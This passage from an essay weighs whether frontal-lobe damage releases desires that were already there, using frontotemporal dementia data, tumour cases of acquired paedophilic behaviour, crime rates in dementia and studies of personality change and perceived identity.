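These cases make it reasonable to believe in release, but they show the release of reflexes and habits, whereas people usually have desires in mind when a considerate man turns coarse. A reflex is a fixed response to a particular stimulus. A habit is a learned routine that a familiar object or setting can trigger, and it can be quite complicated, like pouring a drink. A desire is directed at something the person wants, and it can shape behaviour even when that thing is absent.

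One way to tell a drive from a reflex or habit is to remove the trigger. The grasping hand relaxes once nothing touches the palm, and a patient who puts on any spectacles he sees does not go looking for more, but someone who wants a cigarette will search the house for one. Another is to block the usual route. If the shop is shut, the smoker tries a neighbour, whereas someone acting from habit has no goal that would make him look for another way. A drive should also subside once it is satisfied. A drink should quench thirst, but after putting on one pair of spectacles, the patient still put on a second.

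Sham rage falls somewhere between. It could start without an obvious trigger and, unlike a grip, it involved the whole body. But the cat had no identifiable grievance and did not plan an attack.

The inference from released habits to released desires is especially doubtful when the desire involves a plan, because frontal damage often impairs planning, as it apparently did in Gage. Loss of inhibition might release a response that lower circuits can already produce, but it could not by itself supply the steps of a careful theft.

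If the retired teacher eats chips from a stranger's plate because they are within reach, and forgets them when the waiter removes the plate, he resembles Lhermitte's patients. If he leaves home to find chips, hides them from his wife and tries another café when the first is closed, he wants them. His family would still have to find out whether he wanted them before he fell ill.

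## What happens to drives in frontotemporal dementia?

If the frontal lobes hold drives in check, a disease that slowly destroys those lobes should make the drives stronger, or at least more visible. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is a useful test because it can change eating, sexual behaviour, temper and manners in the same person, and doctors have counted how often these changes occur. However, the disease also damages the anterior temporal lobes and deeper structures, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with a loss of frontal control.

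### The disease and its diagnosis

Doctors diagnose bvFTD by criteria from an international group of specialists. *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia* (Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues, 2011) lists six features, which must persist or recur to count. A patient whose behaviour or thinking is getting steadily worse needs three of them for a diagnosis of "possible" bvFTD. The diagnosis becomes "probable" when the patient's everyday functioning has also declined and a scan shows damage consistent with bvFTD.

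To test the criteria, the group reviewed the records of 176 people whose brains showed the pathology of frontotemporal dementia at autopsy. Their symptoms began at an average age of 58. Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Fourteen years later*, counted the same features in 110 patients at a Sydney clinic. The table gives the rates at first assessment for both groups. The 2011 figures for lost empathy and repetitive behaviour come from a later review, *Multidimensional Clinical Assessment in Frontotemporal Dementia and Its Spectrum*.

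| Feature | Rascovsky and colleagues | Piguet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy or inertia | 84% | 89% |
| Disinhibition | 76% | 81% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | up to 70% | 83% |
| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | up to 70% | 53% |
| Changed eating, or putting objects in the mouth | 59% | 81% |
| Poor planning and mental control, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 68% | 15% |

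The two groups differ most on the last feature. Piguet and colleagues consider it too strict, partly because some patients with bvFTD have marked memory problems.

The criteria for disinhibition cover a wide mix of acts, including kissing strangers, making crude sexual remarks, pushing into a queue, eating with an open mouth and telling people one's credit card number. The sexual remarks could express a drive that the patient used to hold back, but giving away a card number satisfies no obvious drive.

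Frontal damage can also release infant reflexes, such as the grasp reflex. According to the records, only 26 per cent of the patients had these reflexes, so most of the disinhibited patients did not. Disinhibition is therefore not simply one part of a general return to infant behaviour. This doesn't count against other kinds of release, since different frontal areas restrain the grasp reflex.

### Apathy and lost empathy

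Apathy is the most common symptom in both groups. Rascovsky and colleagues define it as a loss of motivation, drive or interest. A patient may give up his job and his hobbies, or need to be told to start brushing his teeth and told again to finish. In Sydney, 81 per cent of patients had apathy together with disinhibition, loss of empathy or both. Only eight of the 110 had both disinhibition and loss of empathy without apathy.

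The diagnosis creates some of this overlap, because every patient in the Sydney study had to have at least three of the six features. But brain banks chose the 2011 cases by their pathology, whether or not they met the new criteria, and apathy was still the most common feature.

Many patients with frontotemporal dementia sit in a chair until someone tells them to move. A pure release account, in which the disease only removes restraint on existing drives, predicts the opposite. People who had spent their lives holding back their desires should become more active in pursuing them, and their families should struggle to keep them at home.

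The release theory can accommodate apathy, since Jackson expected every injury to cause losses as well as released behaviour. The disease could damage one region that restrains behaviour and another that supplies motivation. This is quite possible, and some studies link apathy to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rather than to the orbitofrontal cortex. But this explanation weakens the theory, because Jackson attributed released behaviour to lower centres that were still healthy, and a patient who has lost much of his motivation doesn't obviously have healthy drives to release.

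Loss of empathy raises the same problem as Gage's swearing. If a woman who no longer notices or minds hurting her sister tells her, "You've got fat," a passing thought is enough to explain the remark, so it is not evidence that she had often wanted to say it.

### Eating

Hunger is the easiest drive to test, because researchers can put out food and measure what people eat. In *Binge eating is associated with right orbitofrontal-insular-striatal atrophy in frontotemporal dementia* (Woolley, Gorno-Tempini and colleagues, 2007), 32 patients with various neurodegenerative diseases and 18 healthy people ate freely in a laboratory. Patients and their spouses lived at a research centre for a week, according to the researchers' university (UCSF, 2009). Some patients with frontotemporal dementia kept eating while acknowledging that they were full. The binge eaters had lost tissue in the right orbitofrontal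 cortex, insula (a buried fold of cortex that registers the state of the body) and striatum (a deep structure involved in reward and habit).

Feeling full normally ends a meal, and here it did not, so in one sense a check on eating was missing. But someone who eats after his hunger has gone is not showing hunger released from control. He may be eating for the taste, as healthy people do with dessert, or because the food is within reach, like the patient with the two pairs of spectacles. Taking the food away would help to show which.

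*Eating Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementias* reports a later feeding study in which patients with bvFTD who consumed more calories had lost more tissue in the cingulate cortex, the thalamus, the cerebellum and some visual areas, but not in the orbitofrontal cortex. The article infers that a loss of inhibitory control was not the cause of the higher intake. This follows only if the inhibition comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, and Woolley and colleagues did find damage there. Alzforum's *Brain Imaging Gets the Scoop on Eating Disorders in FTD* suggests that the patients may not know when they are full. That can't be the whole explanation, because some patients kept eating even though they said they were full.

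Patients' food preferences also change. *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a group of 22 patients, of whom 86 per cent had developed food fads or a taste for sweet things and 55 per cent had binges. Release can explain some of the taste for sweets, since many adults eat fewer sweet things than they would like. The new-disturbance account better explains the fads, in which a patient insists on a few odd or unvarying foods that he may never have liked before. The disease also shrinks the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate appetite, and the shrinkage is marked in patients with severe feeding problems. So the appetite itself may have changed, whether or not restraint has weakened.

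Appetite can also change in the opposite direction. *Two cases of food aversion with semantic dementia* describes two patients with a related disease that starts in the anterior temporal lobes and destroys knowledge of words and things. One lost a great deal of weight and held fixed false beliefs about their body, despite the family's reassurance. The other kept to low-calorie diets, binged in secret and then exercised compulsively. The release of a drive normally held in check might explain the binges, but it doesn't explain the aversion to food.

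### Sex

Of all the drives, sexual behaviour is the one that release explains worst, although it has done much to popularise the idea of disinhibition. Doctors used to assume that bvFTD made people hypersexual, according to *Dementia found to decrease sexual activity* (Journal of Alzheimer's Disease, 2015). Striking single cases probably encouraged this assumption, since medical journals are more likely to report on a husband who propositions a neighbour than on one who has stopped touching his wife.

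However, when researchers count cases, few patients with bvFTD have become more sexually active. Mendez and Shapira (2013) found that sexual activity had increased in six of 47 patients with bvFTD, or 13 per cent, and in none of 58 with Alzheimer's disease. The increase is therefore real and seems specific to bvFTD. Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Sexual Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia*, interviewed the carers of 49 people with dementia, 21 of whom had bvFTD. The main changes in bvFTD were that patients showed less affection, started sex less often and responded less when their partners started it. A minority behaved in unusual sexual ways, but they too had lost interest in their partners.

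If the release account is right, a stronger or freer sex drive should be noticeable at home, where it breaks no rule. A man who makes lewd remarks to a waitress but ignores his wife may have less desire than before and a much weaker sense of what is appropriate to say. A defender of the release account could reply that he had always wanted other women and had been attentive to his wife out of duty. Carers' reports of his present behaviour can't rule this out, but the same would have to be true of many other marriages to explain the pattern.

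A few cases support the other accounts more directly. Mendez (2022), in *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions*, describes patients with damage to the right temporal lobe who began actively seeking sexual stimulation and were aroused by things that had not excited them before. If that history is accurate, the arousal is new, and there was nothing for the patient to suppress. But Mendez also thinks some deviant advances, including sexual interest in children, may come from lifelong predispositions that the patient had repressed. This is the full release account, and it could be right for those patients, but it needs evidence from before the illness, as do similar claims about people who offend after a brain tumour.

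If one brake held back all the appetites, losing it should increase them together. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* statistically grouped symptoms by how often they occurred in the same patients. Overeating and a craving for sweets were strongly tied to a group that the researchers called indiscriminate consumption. Heavier drinking and hypersexuality were only moderately tied to it, with loadings of 0.22 and 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. These symptoms may share some cause, perhaps in the brain's reward system, but a patient who cannot stop eating is not especially likely to make sexual advances.

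### Theft, trespass and violence

Families and courts most need to know whether an illness has exposed someone's character when that person's behaviour is criminal. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They counted acts that began during the illness and broke the law or could have led to legal trouble, whether or not anyone was charged. In the table, "semantic variant" refers to the anterior temporal disease that the patients with food aversion had.

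| Behaviour | bvFTD (171 patients) | Semantic variant (89) | Alzheimer's disease (545) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criminal behaviour | 37.4% | 27.0% | 7.7% |
| Theft | 14.6% | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| Traffic violations | 13.5% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Sexual advances | 8.2% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Trespassing | 7.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Violence towards people | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Public urination | 4.1% | 0% | 0.2% |

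Criminal behaviour was among the first signs of the illness in 14 per cent of the patients with bvFTD. The traffic violations are weak evidence of an effect of the disease, because about 13 per cent of ordinary drivers aged 72 and over had violations in another study. Theft is stronger evidence, because it was twenty times as common in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's disease.

More recently, *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies and found higher average rates of offending, at 53 per cent in bvFTD, 35 per cent in the semantic variant and 12 per cent in Alzheimer's disease. These averages seem to give small studies the same weight as large ones, and the small studies reported more offending, so the true rate in bvFTD may be nearer to the San Francisco figure. Definitions also vary a lot from study to study, but the ranking of the diseases stays the same,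 which makes chance or old age an unlikely explanation.

Schroeter and colleagues report that people with frontotemporal dementia offend more than the general population before diagnosis, but no more, and often less, afterwards. In a Finnish register study that Mendez reviews, men with the disease committed their first recorded crime an average of 2.7 years before diagnosis. The decline after diagnosis is weak evidence against the idea that the disease releases drives held in check. Offending should keep rising if the disease steadily weakens restraint, but families start to supervise patients after a diagnosis, and patients may also stop driving or become more apathetic, all of which could reduce offending.

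Patients with bvFTD who steal differ from people with kleptomania, according to Mendez. They do not feel tense before the theft or relieved after it, they don't usually go looking for chances to steal, and they take things only when something that interests them is there. In this they resemble the patients who used whatever object lay in front of them more than people who had always wanted to steal and had held back. Liljegren and colleagues describe one exception, a woman with the semantic variant who brought plastic bags into shops to fill with the things she meant to steal. She plainly wanted what she took, but the craving sounds new. She stole sweets, frozen dinners and loose change from unlocked cars, and had become fascinated by shiny objects. A woman with bvFTD emptied bags of rubbish from a moving car because she enjoyed watching each piece bounce on the road, and I doubt she had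 been suppressing a wish to do this for years.

Violence should be the best evidence for released anger, but it is fairly rare. In the San Francisco notes, about half of the violence in bvFTD was verbal. In the Finnish data, 94 per cent of offences were traffic or property offences. Mendez finds that patients who attack someone are usually reacting to something rather than carrying out a plan. His review also reports that people with bvFTD tend to feel negative emotions, including anger, less than they used to. A patient who feels less anger can still hit a nurse who startles him if he has also lost the fear and shame that would have stopped him.

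The type of disease matters as well. Several abnormal proteins can build up in the brain in frontotemporal dementia, including tau. In *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2019), a study of 220 Swedish patients, criminal behaviour was more likely when the protein was not tau. How tempted people were to steal before they became ill presumably doesn't determine which protein they get. But the protein may affect where the damage falls, so a defender of release can say that only some forms of the disease damage the brain areas that hold drives in check.

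### Knowing that it is wrong

In 2010 Mendez described four people with frontotemporal dementia who had committed crimes. They understood what they were doing and what might follow, but were not concerned enough to stop. In a later review, he found the same pattern more widely. Patients can often state the rule they have broken and describe the likely consequences while their memory and reasoning are still fairly good.

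Liljegren and colleagues read this as a failure of inhibition: the patient knows that the act is wrong but lacks the frontal circuits that would prevent it. Mendez's phrase suggests instead that the knowledge no longer carries any feeling. If only inhibition has failed, the patient should still feel conflicted, like a dieter who hates himself for eating biscuits, whereas a patient who has stopped caring should be calm. One of Liljegren and colleagues' patients, who kept approaching strangers to ask for their telephone numbers, told the police that he felt no remorse. The thieves who feel neither tension nor relief are also calm.

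Laboratory work supports the second reading. bvFTD most damages the self-conscious emotions, such as embarrassment and guilt, which depend on seeing oneself through other people's eyes. Patients also have weaker bodily reactions to emotional scenes, as measured by skin sweating. So lost guidance is the better explanation for many of these offenders, who have lost concern rather than knowledge. But release, or a strong new craving, better explains the shoplifter who told his doctors that he felt guilty.

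Patients with bvFTD also have measurable trouble holding back responses. Mendez notes that they do badly on the Hayling test, in which a person must finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense there and so has to suppress the obvious one. This is good evidence that they have lost some inhibition, but it doesn't show that they had been holding back hidden desires, since a patient could fail the test without having any improper wishes.

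### Two kinds of disinhibition

These differences fit the distinction in *Person-Based Versus Generalized Impulsivity Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2016) between breaking social rules, which Paholpak and colleagues called "person-based" disinhibition, and general impulsivity. They asked the caregivers of 16 patients with bvFTD and 21 with early-onset Alzheimer's disease to fill in a questionnaire about disinhibition, and sorted the questions into these two sets.

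Magrath Guimet and colleagues found some support for the split in brain scans. Person-based disinhibition was associated with changes in the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain that helps people read the actions and intentions of others. Impulsivity was associated with changes in the right orbitofrontal cortex. The study had 16 patients, so the exact locations could easily shift in a larger one. If the release account applies to bvFTD, it applies to impulsivity. But Mendez's review finds that the disinhibition of bvFTD is mostly person-based, so release would explain the smaller part of it.

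Magrath Guimet and colleagues propose an explanation borrowed from research on language. In this theory, people use two systems to deal with meaning. One stores knowledge. Separate brain areas handle how a thing looks, sounds and feels, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes binds these into a concept, such as "funeral" or "stranger". The other is a control system, in the lower outer part of the frontal lobes and further back in the brain, that selects the knowledge a situation calls for. A patient whose store is damaged may no longer understand why a joke is wrong at a funeral. If the control system is damaged, he still has the knowledge but doesn't bring it to mind before he speaks.

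Two other forms of frontotemporal dementia have been offered as evidence against the idea that the frontal lobes simply hold drives in check. The semantic variant damages the anterior temporal lobes, and disinhibition is one of its most frequent early symptoms. The nonfluent variant, which makes speech slow and effortful, affects the frontal lobes more than the temporal lobes, yet its disinhibition is milder and mostly impulsive. If the frontal lobes simply held drives in check, we would expect the reverse. The comparison isn't decisive, because the nonfluent variant begins mainly in frontal areas for speech and may leave the orbitofrontal cortex fairly intact for some time, so that region could still be restraining drives.

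Lost social knowledge also can't explain the offenders who can recite the rule they have just broken, unless they have lost the finer knowledge of how to apply it, such as how close is too close or when a stranger wants the conversation to end. Patients with bvFTD are poor at reading faces, especially when the expression is slight, and they lose the ability to infer what others feel before the ability to infer what others believe. A man could therefore know that he must not upset people and not notice that he is upsetting them.

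### Patients with something to do

Questionnaires rely on relatives' memory and seldom record the circumstances of the behaviour. Godefroy, Tanguy and their colleagues instead watched patients directly, in situations staged to resemble ordinary life. Among 17 patients with bvFTD, they distinguished a group with social disinhibition from a group with a mixture of impulsive and compulsive behaviour. This division is close to Paholpak's, although they used a different method.

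The Paris researchers also found that disinhibited behaviour fell when the patients had a task. Shallice and colleagues' patient was similar, picking up stray objects mostly in the gaps between tasks. The lost-guidance account explains this more easily than release does, since an instruction gives the patient the purpose that he can no longer supply for himself. A defender of release has to find a substitute for the lost brake, as with Gage's recovery, and might say that the task kept the patients too busy to act on their urges, but then the urges cannot have been very strong.

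## Do orbitofrontal injuries reveal urges that were already there?

Frontotemporal dementia only gets worse, so doctors never see how a patient would behave if his frontal lobes recovered. They sometimes can when the cause is a tumour, because a tumour that presses on the brain can stop the tissue beneath it from working without killing it, and a surgeon may be able to remove it. In the best-known case of this kind, the new behaviour was sexual interest in children.

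### The teacher from Virginia

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, neurologists at the University of Virginia, published the case of a 40-year-old schoolteacher in 2003. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* draws on their report and interviews with them. During 2000, the man collected sex magazines and visited pornographic websites, focusing largely on images of children and adolescents. When he began to make advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police. A court convicted him, and he then failed a treatment programme for sexual addiction because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

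The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, distraught and thinking of suicide. There he propositioned nurses and talked of raping his landlady. A scan showed a tumour the size of an egg pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex. After surgeons removed it, his behaviour improved, and he eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. After a second operation, the urges subsided again.

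According to Swerdlow, the teacher knew that what he was doing was wrong, although he thought there was nothing wrong with him. He told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else. It is harder to tell whether he still cared that it was wrong, because his distress on the eve of prison may have had other causes.

Very little is known about his earlier sexual interests. Burns thought the tumour might have "released some pre-existing urges", but added, "we just don't know." According to the case report, the patient did not remember having abnormal urges for most of his life, but this is weak evidence, since he was facing prison and had good reason to deny an old interest in children.

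The behaviour came and went with the tumour twice, so the tumour was almost certainly a cause. But all three accounts predict this pattern. If the tumour had disabled a brake, removing it would restore the brake and bring the old urge back under control. If it had dulled his concern for the child and his fear of consequences, those feelings would return once the pressure on his brain was relieved. And if it had distorted his sexual desire, removing it could end the distortion.

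On the release account, he should still have been attracted to children after the operation but able to resist, whereas on the new-disturbance account the attraction itself should have gone. CBS News reports that his urges subsided, which, taken literally, favours the new-disturbance account. But doctors know about a man's urges only from what he does and says, and a convicted man who wants to go home has a reason to say they have gone.

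Cases like this are very rare. Patrick Kelly, then head of neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, said he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one turn someone into a paedophile. The release account explains this well, because a frontal tumour that only removes restraint would produce this behaviour only in the few people who already had the urge. But the behaviour would also be rare if it required an unusual combination of damage.

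### A tumour that also pressed on the hypothalamus

Sartori, Scarpazza and colleagues (2016), in *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex*, argue for such a combination. Their patient was a respected 64-year-old paediatrician who had been married for over forty years and had no history of abnormal sexual behaviour. Someone caught him behaving sexually towards a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office, where he had left the door wide open. His wife said that he had become irritable about two years earlier. She said he had then stolen postcards from museum shops and, one night, looked at adult pornography without worrying that she might walk in.

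Unlike the teacher, the paediatrician seemed not to grasp how serious his act was. He did badly on tests of moral reasoning and of recognising other people's feelings. A scan found a slow-growing tumour, about four centimetres by three, at the base of the skull. It pressed on the orbitofrontal cortex and also on the hypothalamus, which is involved in sexual motivation. All his symptoms receded after surgery, including the sexual urges.

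Sartori and his team suggest that pressure on the hypothalamus changed the direction of his desire, while pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex stopped him from restraining it. They think neither would have been enough alone, and they point out that patients with frontal damage often behave inappropriately without any change in whom they desire. Their explanation combines the new-disturbance account with a loss of restraint. It assumes that he had an ordinary ability to restrain urges in general, but not that this urge was already there.

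A changed drive is a serious possibility in this case because the tumour reached the hypothalamus, which helps to produce the drive. The evidence is mostly anatomical, though. The operation relieved both regions at once, so his recovery can't show which of them mattered. The teacher's tumour affected the right orbitofrontal cortex, with no reported damage to the hypothalamus, so if his desires also changed, something other than hypothalamic damage must have changed them.

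### An old injury and a late urge

*Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient*, a letter published in 2010, describes a 75-year-old man whose new desires were for adults. He was married, religious and active in his parish's charities. In 1966, a fall while working as a carpenter left him with a severe brain injury, and a scan four decades later still showed damage to the right orbitofrontal region. He came to a clinic in 2008 because he was worried about his memory, and revealed that for about a year, when he was alone and met younger women, he had felt strong desire and had been unable to stop himself from making advances. Sexual thoughts also intruded at other times. He was ashamed because this went against his strict moral principles.

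Lost guidance is an unlikely explanation, because his shame shows that he still knew his principles and felt their force. Many people would also suspect a devout man with strict habits of having suppressed his desires all his life. Attraction to younger women is common, and he may well have felt it for years.

The dates, however, are a problem for the release account. If the tissue he lost in 1966 had been holding back his sexual impulses, they should have emerged in his thirties rather than his seventies. Other parts of the brain could have taken over this restraint and then weakened with age, but that would make the later weakening more important than the orbitofrontal injury. His score on an impulsiveness questionnaire was normal, and he said the advances happened when he was alone, so he may still have been able to restrain himself in company. The letter nevertheless presents the case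 as consistent with earlier reports of sexual disinhibition after orbitofrontal damage.

### What the collected cases add

Joyal's *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* collects 64 published cases of sexual behaviour towards children after brain damage or disease. For 38 of them, nobody had recorded the patient's earlier sexual interests. Of the other 26 patients, five had been sexually interested in children before the damage and 21 had shown no sign of it.

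The five cases are the best candidates for release of an existing urge, but they don't all fit equally well. One, a man of 69 with probable bvFTD, had committed incest with his daughter before he fell ill, so his restraint was failing long before the disease. The 21 count against release only to the extent that someone would have known about an earlier interest, and people hide a sexual interest in children more carefully than almost any other.

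Joyal doubts that most of these patients had acquired a new sexual preference. Many had also made advances to adults, exposed themselves, stolen or become aggressive, which suggests a broader loss of control or a general increase in sexual behaviour. The teacher fits this description, since he also propositioned adult women. In the model of arousal that Joyal uses, one kind of inhibition blocks an act at the last moment, and another works earlier by reducing the sexual appeal of an unsuitable person. This earlier kind guides attraction more than it restrains an existing drive, so if the damage impairs it, a child may become a sexual target for a man who never had to resist such an attraction before.

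All but one of the 64 patients were men. This imbalance is some evidence that a predisposition matters, because a general loss of restraint should affect women too, and lifelong paedophilia is also found mostly in men. But Joyal suggests that hormones or other factors linked to male sex drive could produce the same pattern.

Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues compared the brains of people with acquired and lifelong pedophilia in *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (2021). They found 19 usable cases of the acquired form, with damage in very different places, so they used lesion network mapping, which tests whether scattered lesions with the same symptom are connected to a common network. They traced each patient's damage onto a standard brain, then looked in resting scans of 100 healthy people for regions whose activity rose and fell together with activity at the same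 location.

Ninety-five per cent of the lesions belonged to one network, which included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, areas near the midline at the back of the brain, and parts of the temporal lobes. Other studies link these regions to controlling actions, recognising emotions and working out what other people think. For the lifelong form, the team pooled scanning studies of 436 people with paedophilia and 449 comparison subjects, and found no region where the studies reliably agreed.

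The network result is probably less consistent than the 95 per cent figure suggests. Four of the 19 patients had bvFTD, which has no clear lesion to trace, so the team used the same map of typical bvFTD damage for all four, which guaranteed that their results would agree. In several other cases the researchers had to draw the lesion from a written description. They also did not compare these lesions with ones that had caused other kinds of disinhibition, so the network may be involved in disinhibited behaviour generally.

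Scarpazza and colleagues conclude that the acquired and lifelong forms are probably distinct disorders. This is plausible, given that the lifelong form usually appears in adolescence and the acquired form does not. But the difference in the scans is weak evidence about whether damage releases a hidden interest. If it does, the lesion should be in whatever was restraining the interest, and there is no reason to expect the scan to resemble that of someone who has had the interest all his life.

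The team also argues more directly that hidden urges are a "less likely" explanation, though they want more research. All 19 patients had poor impulse control, and nine of the 13 with relevant information had impaired moral judgement or social understanding. The team proposes that the behaviour requires both failures together. It isn't clear why this would make hidden urges less likely. A man could have restrained a hidden urge partly by self-control and partly by understanding the harm, and losing both would then release it. The teacher was also one of four patients whose moral judgement was intact, so not every patient had both failures.

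The way these patients offend is more informative. *Profiling acquired pedophilia*, a draft paper by Camperio Ciani, Scarpazza and colleagues, reviews 22 published cases. There was no premeditation in any of the ten cases where this was known. Eleven of 12 patients made no attempt to hide what they did, all eight with a recorded response to arrest confessed at once, and six of eight felt guilty. None of the 18 with a known history had committed a sexual offence before.

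A clean record does not rule out an earlier urge, because a man who had successfully resisted the urge would also have a clean record. The lack of concealment is harder to explain as the simple release of an existing urge, because a man who had hidden such an interest for decades and lost only the ability to resist it would probably go on hiding it. These patients seem to have lost foresight as well, like the paediatrician who left his door open. Camperio Ciani and colleagues then examined 66 Italian court cases and used a statistical program to sort the offenders into two groups by their circumstances and behaviour. All seven men with a known neurological cause fell into the same group of 25. The other 18 men in that group had never had a neurological diagnosis, but the files gave no sign that anyone had tested them, so some of them may also have been ill.

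### What earlier personality predicts

If brain damage reveals urges that a person was already holding back, their earlier personality should partly predict how they behave after the injury. People who had always struggled to control a bad temper, for example, should become the angriest patients.

King and Manzel (2020), in *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, found something close to the opposite in a study of 97 people with lasting brain damage from events such as strokes and operations for benign tumours. A relative or close friend rated each patient's personality before and after the damage, including irritability, distress and social behaviour. Jarrett (2018), in *When personality changes from bad to good*, reports that 54 patients changed for the worse, 22 changed for the better and 21 did not change. The patients who improved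 had been more troubled beforehand than the rest.

One of them, Patient 3534, had a tumour removed at 70, which left damage to the front of her brain on both sides. Her husband, who had known her for 58 years, described her as stern, irritable and grumpy before the operation. Afterwards she was "happier, more outgoing, and more talkative than ever before". Patient 2410, a man of 30, had been short-tempered and "mopey" before surgery for a burst or bulging artery in the brain. Afterwards he laughed, joked and took things more easily.

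Part of this pattern may come from how patients were rated. A grumpy person has more room to improve than a cheerful one, and a husband who nearly lost his wife may remember her old moods as worse than they were. Patients also counted as improved if they got better in any one of five areas, so some may have had new problems in others. But improvement was most consistently linked to damage at the very front of both frontal lobes and in a nearby area on the right, and relatives' biased memories alone would be unlikely to produce that link.

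King and Manzel suggest that the damage dampened emotions that had been unusually strong. So a frontal injury can weaken a troublesome motive as well as remove restraint on one. Jarrett mentions a related 2007 finding that Vietnam veterans with damage to certain brain regions involved in emotion and decision-making were less likely to have developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

These patients are hard to reconcile with the view that damage reveals a worse person underneath. If Patient 3534's cheerfulness counts as something her frontal lobes had always held in check, just as other patients' rudeness does, then release could explain any outcome and so would predict nothing. Nor is a hidden worse self needed to explain why more than twice as many patients got worse as got better, because damage to any complicated system is more likely to make it work badly than well. The study doesn't rule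 out release in some patients, particularly since the damage behind the improvements was mostly outside the orbitofrontal cortex.

Larger collections of patients give a less dramatic picture of personality change than the famous cases. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (the lead author is not the Virginia neurologist), reviewed 101 studies of people whose brains had been injured by an outside force. The studies most often described irritability, depression, mood swings, angry outbursts and social withdrawal. Seventeen studies reported depression, five reported disinhibited behaviour and two reported profane language. The review left out research on disinhibition that did not mention personality, so these counts understate disinhibition. But depression and withdrawal are as hard for the release account to explain as apathy is in bvFTD.

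The same review gives a reason to be careful with any before-and-after comparison. In one small study, 69 per cent of severely injured patients and 80 per cent of relatives reported a change of personality five years later. The two groups agreed that the patients had become less excitable, but on almost nothing else about which traits had changed. If patients and relatives cannot agree on what changed, it will be even harder to establish which urges the patients used to have but never acted on. Burns and colleagues also find little good evidence that a failure of frontal inhibition best explains the changes that clinicians call disinhibition.

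### Who people think the patient really is

Relatives often have a strong sense of whether the patient is still the person they knew. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) measured this in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, through online support groups. Each knew someone with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement. The table gives their average answers.

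| Question | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath? (1 to 5, where 5 is most) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger? (1 to 4, where 4 is all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How far has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

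Of the three diseases studied, families saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia, although all three disrupted daily life about equally. Of the symptoms tested, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of the sense that the person had gone, with a standardised effect of 0.73. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. The sample came from support groups and may not represent all families, but the difference between the effects of moral change and memory loss is too large to dismiss easily.

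On average, these relatives tended to feel that they were losing the patient. If they had believed that the disease exposed his real character, they should have found him more himself. Their impression deserves some weight, since a wife of forty years has seen far more of the patient's earlier life than his neurologist has. But she could not directly observe an urge that he never acted on or mentioned, and she may prefer to blame the disease.

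An experiment in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) suggests that such judgements depend partly on whether the change is welcome. The 140 volunteers each read one of two invented stories about a railway worker called Phineas, who survives an iron spike through the head. In one story he goes from extremely kind before the accident to extremely cruel after it, and in the other he goes from cruel to kind. The volunteers then chose a number from 1 (he was still the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed).

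The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Both groups leaned towards judging him the same person, so few readers can have thought that the real Phineas had plainly died. The difference was modest, but it can't come from the size or cause of the change, because the two stories matched on both. Tobia found a similar difference with a story about a young Russian nobleman who means to give his land to the peasants and changes his mind in middle age. Readers were more inclined to see the older man as the same person when he went from keeping the land to giving it up. A follow-up, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, reports that the direction of a change also affects people's ethical judgements about such cases.

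Tobia leaves open whether improvement and decline really matter to personal identity. If they don't, the readers' intuitions are poor evidence about identity. Either way, their answers are not evidence about what the brain was doing before the accident. The husband of Patient 3534 might say surgery had let out the cheerful woman she always was, while a husband whose wife became cruel after the same operation might say he had lost her.

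## Is the orbitofrontal cortex a brake?

Whether frontal damage releases urges depends partly on what the lost tissue did. If the orbitofrontal cortex normally holds urges back, losing it could release them. But it might instead track how good or bad each option is, given what has just happened and who is watching. Someone who lost that ability would still have urges and could still hold them back, but would often see no reason to.

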